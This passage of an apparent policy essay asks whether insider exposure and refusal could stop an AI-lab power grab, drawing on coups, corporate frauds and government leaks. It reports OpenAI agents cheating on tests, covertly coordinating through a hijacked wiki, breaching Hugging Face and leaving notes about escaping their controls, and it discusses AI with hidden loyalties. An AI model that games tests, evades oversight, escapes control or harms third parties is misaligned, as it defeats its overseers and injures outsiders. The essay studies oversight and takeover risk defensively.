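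Both commanders had a reason to make their refusals sound firm, because officers who had considered the plan could have faced charges. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that they disagreed about whether Freire Gomes had threatened to arrest the president. But they agreed on the main point, and judges later convicted Bolsonaro. He is serving a 27-year sentence under house arrest, although a majority of the Supreme Court has backed a law that could shorten it (The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026)).

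The Cline Center originally listed the events of December 2022 in Brazil as an attempted coup and later reclassified them as a conspiracy. Anyone who used the number of conspiracies to measure how often insiders expose plots would count this as a plot that insiders exposed, even though two of the best-placed insiders in the country had kept it secret for more than a year.

### Exposure and refusal

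People can stop a coup by exposing it to those outside the plot or by refusing to give the plotters something they need. Those who say that "somebody would stop it" often conflate the two.

| Case | Did anyone expose the plot before launch? | Did people refuse to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2016 | Yes, about seven hours before | Yes, including the major |
| South Korea, 2024 | A lawmaker warned of it but published no proof | Partly, as soldiers and police held back |
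| Brazil, 2022 | No, the commanders described it 15 months later | Yes, two of the three commanders |

A refusal matters more when the person is harder to replace. When O.K. texted his commander that he could not fly, the plotters lost one pilot from an operation that reportedly involved seven helicopters. His visit to the intelligence agency harmed the plot much more. Freire Gomes commanded the army, so he could seriously damage the plot by refusing in private, without the publicity and doubts that whistleblowers face.

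Refusal is also easier to justify. A commander who declines to sign a decree doesn't have to prove that anyone is guilty. The soldiers outside the National Assembly could obey slowly instead of openly refusing. If history makes people confident that insiders would prevent a power grab, much of that confidence should rest on refusals like these.

Forethought warns that AI could take that protection away. The coup cases look more like a power grab than any corporate fraud does, but the warning applies especially to them because all three plots depended on soldiers and officials.

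A plotter who could work through AI would avoid both the refusals and many of the disclosures. A bystander can expose a plot that doesn't need them, but only if they learn of it, and in each of these cases the witnesses learned of the plan because the planners wanted help. The plotters told O.K. about the operation only because they needed someone to fly, Bolsonaro showed the commanders the decree only because he needed their troops, and Gun saw the NSA's email because the Americans wanted British help.

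Tamm is an exception, because nobody recruited him to the wiretapping programme or asked him to approve it. He discovered it because it disrupted the paperwork he handled for other cases. A lab would still have witnesses like him as long as people reviewed training changes, computing budgets or access records, even if the plotters needed little help from them.

### How similar are lab staff to soldiers and spies?

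Exposing a plot at a lab usually carries less legal risk than leaking government secrets. Someone who gives an American newspaper classified documents can face ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act, and a jury can't acquit them because the disclosure served the public. An employee who tells a reporter about a chief executive's plot would more often risk dismissal and a lawsuit. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but prosecutors must show an intent to benefit someone economically. Federal law also protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

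This should make lab staff more willing to speak than intelligence officers. The rough estimates differ little, at about 0.004 disclosures per person per year for lab staff and 0.0024 for the wiretapping programme. Neither estimate is accurate enough to settle the question, and most of the lab leaks concerned much less serious matters.

Soldiers and officials also take an oath. In the United States, they swear to support and defend the Constitution, and many separately sign secrecy agreements. The oath gives them a standard to hold their superiors to, while the secrecy agreement gives them a reason to keep quiet. Lab employees have signed confidentiality agreements but have usually sworn no such oath, and nobody has trained them to recognise an unlawful order. They may be freer than soldiers to speak out, but less sure when they should.

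The differences shrink if the state becomes the lab's partner. Staff who work on classified contracts may need security clearances, and the secrets they handle then have the same legal protection as the NSA's. In a national AI project, most of the people who understood the strongest models might be in that position. The cases of Snowden and Drake would be a much better guide to their behavior than the company cases.

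Even state leakers did not face an opponent who could abolish the courts. A judge threw out the case against Ellsberg because of the government's own misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office. Prosecutors dropped the felony charges against Drake just before trial. Both men accused people who held great power but still had to obey judges and leave office. O.K. is a better guide to the fear a lab insider might feel, because O.K. could not have expected a fair trial if the men he betrayed had won.

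### Which cases fit which phase

No single set of cases matches a power grab from beginning to end, because what employees could see and whether the leaders needed them would change as the plan advanced.

| Phase of the power grab | Closest past cases | Biggest mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders restrict access and records for security reasons | Secret surveillance programmes | Lab staff usually face lighter penalties |
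| The lab sells AI with a secret loyalty | Volkswagen's defeat device, and secret programmes | AI might do most of the engineering |
| Leaders recruit people for the takeover | Coup conspiracies, as in Turkey and Brazil | Leaders may need very few recruits |
| The takeover begins and still needs people | South Korea in 2024 | Staff may not learn of it on television |
| The takeover begins and AI can do the work | None | No human has to agree |

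The wiretapping programme suggests that the restriction of access could take years to be exposed, even with thousands of people cleared to know about it. The programme's staff had a respectable reason for secrecy, as lab staff would. The company frauds give too optimistic a picture here if they lead people to expect an obvious falsehood, such as a failed blood test. They become more useful once a lab sells a product with a hidden loyalty, because customers are then relying on a false claim that an engineer can check against the code.

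Coups are the right comparison for recruitment, the phase in which a plot is most exposed. An invitation to join turns a vague suspicion into knowledge, and the person who receives it can refuse, inform on the plotters, or do both. The Brazilian case suggests that these three responses are not equally likely. Senior people with a lot of influence may prefer to refuse in private, which stops the plot only as long as the plotters need them.

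A forecaster who expects AI to need human help for many years should therefore give considerable weight to the coup cases, including those in which people refused to take part. One who expects AI to replace that help soon should rely more on the secret programmes, and mostly on Tamm's case, because his job put him close enough to notice that something had bypassed the rules without anyone involved asking him to take part.

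## Would exposure stop a power grab?

Thomas Tamm helped to expose the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. By July 2008 Congress had made much of it legal and had given the phone companies that took part protection from lawsuits. Even if an insider notices wrongdoing, speaks up and convinces people, those responsible may still get what they want. Exposure stops them only if the people who learn the truth can withhold something that those responsible need.

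### How exposure ended two frauds

A fraud depends on people not knowing about it. Investors buy shares, customers buy the product and regulators grant licences because they believe something false. Once they learn the truth, investors and customers can stop buying, and regulators can withdraw the licences.

Theranos slowly lost its customers and its licence. On 15 October 2015, the day the first article appeared, Elizabeth Holmes went on television to deny everything, and Tech Worker Handbook describes her leading staff in an obscene chant about the reporter. Two early backers defended the company well into 2016. But by then a complaint from Erika Cheung had prompted federal health regulators to investigate. They banned Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years, and Walgreens ended its contract. In October 2016, almost a year after the article, Theranos announced it was closing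 its laboratory and testing centres. Prosecutors charged Holmes and Ramesh Balwani in 2018, and the company went out of business that September.

Within days of American regulators announcing its cheating on 18 September 2015, Volkswagen stopped selling the affected diesel cars in the United States. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two days of trading, and its chief executive resigned on 23 September. Settlements and penalties in the United States eventually came to more than $20 billion. Volkswagen still sold more cars than any other company in 2016. Most of its customers wanted a car whether or not it had a clean diesel engine, so the company, unlike Theranos, could survive without the fraud.

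### When outsiders carried on as before

Exposure did much less to Facebook. The company paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, but its revenue grew by 37% in 2021, to $118 billion. Users stayed because their friends were there, and advertisers stayed to reach them. Facebook didn't need a licence that a regulator could take away. Dozens of American states sued its parent company over harm to young users, but not until October 2023.

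Regulators had the power to ground Boeing's 737 MAX but were slow to use it. When the public first heard of the MCAS software in November 2018, regulators gave pilots new instructions and let the plane keep flying. The following month, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the plane within about a day and the United States within three. If officials waited for equally clear proof of a power grab, they might not get it until the takeover began.

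The government leaks had mixed results too. Daniel Ellsberg's disclosure embarrassed the American government in 1971, but its troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973. After years of failure, the NSA abandoned the data system that Thomas Drake had criticised. Edward Snowden's disclosures led to a court ruling and a law that ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. Technology companies also began to encrypt much more of their traffic, partly because they feared losing foreign customers. But the internet surveillance programme PRISM survived, and Congress renewed its legal basis in 2018 and 2024.

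Katharine Gun's leak about spying on United Nations delegates is the most worrying precedent. On 17 March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up on the UN vote to authorise invading Iraq, and three days later they invaded anyway. Even if the leak made the vote harder to win, it could not prevent the war, because the two governments were willing to invade without the vote.

### What a lab would still need

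A lab whose leaders were planning a power grab would need mostly the same things as any other lab. This table gives rough judgements about who could cut off each one, how quickly, and how much the lab would still depend on it as the plan advanced.

| What the lab needs | Who could cut it off | How fast | Preparation | Growing advantage | Open seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Nvidia and other designers, the manufacturer TSMC, governments | Days to stop deliveries, months to have much effect | High | Medium | Very low |
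| Electricity | Power companies, grid operators, governments | Minutes, once someone gives the order | High | High | High |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Hours to weeks | High | High, unless the lab has its own data centres | High, with the same exception |
| Capital | Investors, lenders, customers | Days to refuse new money, months before cash runs out | High | Medium | Very low |
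| Staff | The staff themselves | About a day | High | Falling | Very low |
| Government tolerance | Courts, regulators, police, armed forces | Hours by force, months by lawsuit | High | High | The plotters need only hesitation |

Exposure would do the most damage during preparation, when the lab needs all six. If most of the staff quit, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023, research would stop. Investors could refuse to pay for the next data centre.

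Cloud companies can cut off a customer quickly when they want to. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before shutting off its servers, and Parler was offline for a month. Microsoft took longer in 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian and two other outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services seven weeks later, after the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

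A cloud company might be even slower to cut off a lab it partly owns. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. Google DeepMind's parent company designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so fewer outsiders could refuse to serve it.

As the lab's advantage grew, it would rely less on new supplies and more on what it already had. For example, a plan might need 112 units of computing. If the lab can do 10 units in the first month, and new chips let it do two more each month after that, it finishes in seven months. If a leak leads to an embargo that stops all chip deliveries after three months, the lab can still do 14 units a month with the chips it has installed. It finishes in about eight and a half months, so the embargo delays the plan by about six weeks. Cutting off the electricity after three months would instead stop the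 plan when it was less than a third complete.

Cutting off the lab's electricity is the best remaining option at that stage, but it may be hard to do. Some data centres have their own generators, and the lab could have copied its models to other sites. The government might also depend on the lab. If the lab ran the country's pensions and military supplies, as in the earlier example, switching off its data centres would stop both. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several companies, which would make it easier for a government to manage without one of them.

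By the time plotters openly tried to seize power, they would not need new investors, and they could replace strikers with AI. They might not need most of the army either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Exposure would reveal little by then, and the outcome would depend on whether soldiers, police and power companies acted within hours.

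Governments matter most at every stage because they can order the other suppliers to stop. They have the most influence when a lab wants their permission. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure, and California's attorney general had the power to object. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the state won concessions on safety and on OpenAI's charitable assets, and a commitment from the company to stay in California. The investigation and negotiations took about a year and a half.

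### How quickly outsiders responded to OpenAI's agents

The incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents in 2026 are the best evidence of how fast outsiders respond when an AI lab does something dangerous. The agents were taking tests and went to extreme lengths to do well, and nobody suggests that the incidents were part of a power grab.

In May and June, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German website about programming, and nobody outside OpenAI noticed until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The agents had used the site as a message board to share tips on cheating. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it on 4 September (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). As at Volkswagen, insiders talked once outsiders had found the evidence. Unnamed employees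 told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone.

Outsiders learned what an internal OpenAI model could do because it broke into another company's computers. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face reported the breach, and OpenAI admitted the following week that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the main cause was a research model available only inside the company, and calls the incident the most severe of its kind the company has identified.

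| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI's admission |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 3 August | Fifteen states write to OpenAI | 13 |
| 24 August | Alabama issues a subpoena | 34 |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a voluntary disclosure framework | 57 |
| About 30 September | California issues a subpoena | 71 |
| 16 November | California sues | 118 |

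The states' first step was mild. Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) adds that the letter asked OpenAI to stop its most advanced hacking tests until it could show that the tests were under control.

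OpenAI did make some changes. It said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains which incidents the company will disclose and describes six of them. The company also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By the end of September it had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had affected them, and had joined other labs in making nonbinding safety commitments to the White House (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

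None of these measures took away chips, electricity or money. In early September, while the wiki story was in the news, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is harder to monitor than its predecessor. California has asked a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would matter to a company of OpenAI's size only if there were an enormous number of violations.

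Four months of scrutiny also failed to bring out all the facts. OpenAI told Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had been transparent and had worked constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

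The 118 days between the admission and the lawsuit would take up nearly two-thirds of a six-month plot. Even the 13 days before the states' letter might be too long. Forethought expects that very advanced AI could do at least a month's worth of thinking in a day, so in 13 days the plotters' systems could do more than a year's worth of planning for their reply.

The comparison is unfair to the officials in one way, because they were dealing with what looked like an accident. A president who learned of a plot to overthrow the government would respond more forcefully than with a letter about preserving records. But investigators also had an easier job in the OpenAI case, because the company's agents left evidence on other people's computers. The evidence of a power grab would probably be on the lab's own machines, where its leaders could delete it.

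The EU's AI Act is faster on paper, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when. Such a rule also relies on the company to report itself, which plotters would not do.

### Could exposure make things worse?

Plotters who learn that someone has exposed them may act immediately, as they did in Turkey in 2016. That coup failed, but rushing might do less harm to a plan carried out by AI.

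Suppose a plot has a 40% chance of success if it begins today and a 70% chance if the plotters prepare for two more months. If a leak means that the authorities will act within weeks, waiting offers only a 10% chance, so the plotters do better to begin today. The leak therefore lowers their chance of success from 70% to 40%, rather than to the 10% it would be if they could not move early.

The plotters might also give up, especially if doing so could keep them out of prison. Prosecutors might therefore have to consider offering leniency to leaders who handed over control of their AI systems. That would be hard to accept and could encourage others to attempt a power grab, but it would still be better than leaving people who control an army of drones with nothing to lose by fighting.

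An insider who worries about provoking the plotters has a good reason to report privately to someone who can act first, as the Turkish major did. The authorities would then have time to secure the data centres before the lab's leaders knew about the report. A newspaper article would alert the lab's leaders and the authorities at the same time, but a compromised official would find it much harder to bury.

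### Denial and doubt

Holmes's denials failed because inspectors could visit the laboratory. Gun's leaked email was much easier to doubt, as the trouble over its altered spellings showed. AI has since made convincing forgeries easy to produce. If a genuine order to build a secret loyalty leaked, a chief executive could call it fake and anonymously release several forged versions for journalists to debunk, which might make the real order look like another hoax.

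Calling a leaked document a forgery might work even if it fooled people only briefly. A month of argument about whether the document is real would use up a sixth of a six-month plot. It would also give cautious suppliers an excuse to wait, since a power company would be reluctant to disconnect a customer over a document that half the press was calling a forgery.

The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. OpenAI could hardly deny 15,000 edits on a public website. If an outside auditor automatically received a copy of every instruction a lab's executives gave to its strongest models, they could confirm within hours whether a leaked order was genuine. The lab would have to set this up long before anyone needed it.

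### What if people approve?

Exposure also works only if people object to what they learn, and they may not. In February 2020 Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, openly walked into the country's legislature with armed soldiers to press it to approve a loan. A year later his party won a large majority, and in 2024 he won re-election with about 85% of the vote, although lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid a second consecutive term. Many Salvadorans were grateful for a steep fall in murders.

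A lab's leaders might be able to offer something similar. If their AI had cured diseases or stopped a wave of cyberattacks, some people might prefer them to an unpopular government and see a leak about their plans as an attack on leaders who had delivered results. Public approval would not make the power grab legitimate, particularly if the leaders intended to end elections. But it would make officials less willing to cut the lab off, and it would give suppliers a reason to keep serving the lab that the public would support.

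Public support would probably be weaker for a power grab that relied on an AI's secret loyalty. Bukele's voters knew whom they were choosing, whereas a hidden loyalty would deceive everyone who used the lab's AI, including the lab's admirers. A company or ministry that discovered its AI was secretly working for someone else would want to replace the system even if it liked the lab's chief executive.

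### Deterrence

Fear of exposure might stop leaders from attempting a power grab, even if no insider ever speaks up. Forethought suggests that some leaders would try only if they saw an easy opportunity, and even a modest risk of exposure could be enough to deter them.

Suppose a chief executive values a successful power grab at 100, a failed one at −100, and staying rich and free without attempting one at zero. A plot with a 60% chance of success has an expected value of 20, so it is tempting. If exposure would certainly ruin the plot, a one-in-six chance of exposure lowers that value to zero, and a higher chance makes it negative. Insiders could therefore deter this leader even if they would expose only one plot in five.

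Other leaders would be harder to deter. It would take a 44% risk of exposure to deter one who was 90% sure of success. If exposure only halved the plot's chances, because the plotters could strike early or confuse the public, it would take a one-in-three risk to deter the first leader. A chief executive who expected a government to break up the company or bring criminal charges would have less to lose, and might go ahead at almost any risk.

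If members of the 50-person plot disclosed it at the same rate as the FBI hair analysts, it would have a 10% chance of being exposed, which would not deter even the first leader. But leaders act on the risk they expect, and few will have estimated it from past disclosure rates. Chief executives who have seen their staff's private arguments reported on Axios may think a leak is far more likely than those rates imply.
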